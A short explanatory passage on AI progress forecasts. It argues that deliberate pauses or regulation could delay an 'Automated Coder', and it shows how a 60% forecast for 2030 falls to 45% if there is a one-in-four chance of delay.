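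Companies and governments may also slow development deliberately. AI companies paused some training in 2026, and Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The AI Futures Project now says it assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as technically feasible. On that assumption, Halstead, for instance, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. If there is a one in four chance that pauses or regulation will delay it beyond that date, the 60% falls to 45%.
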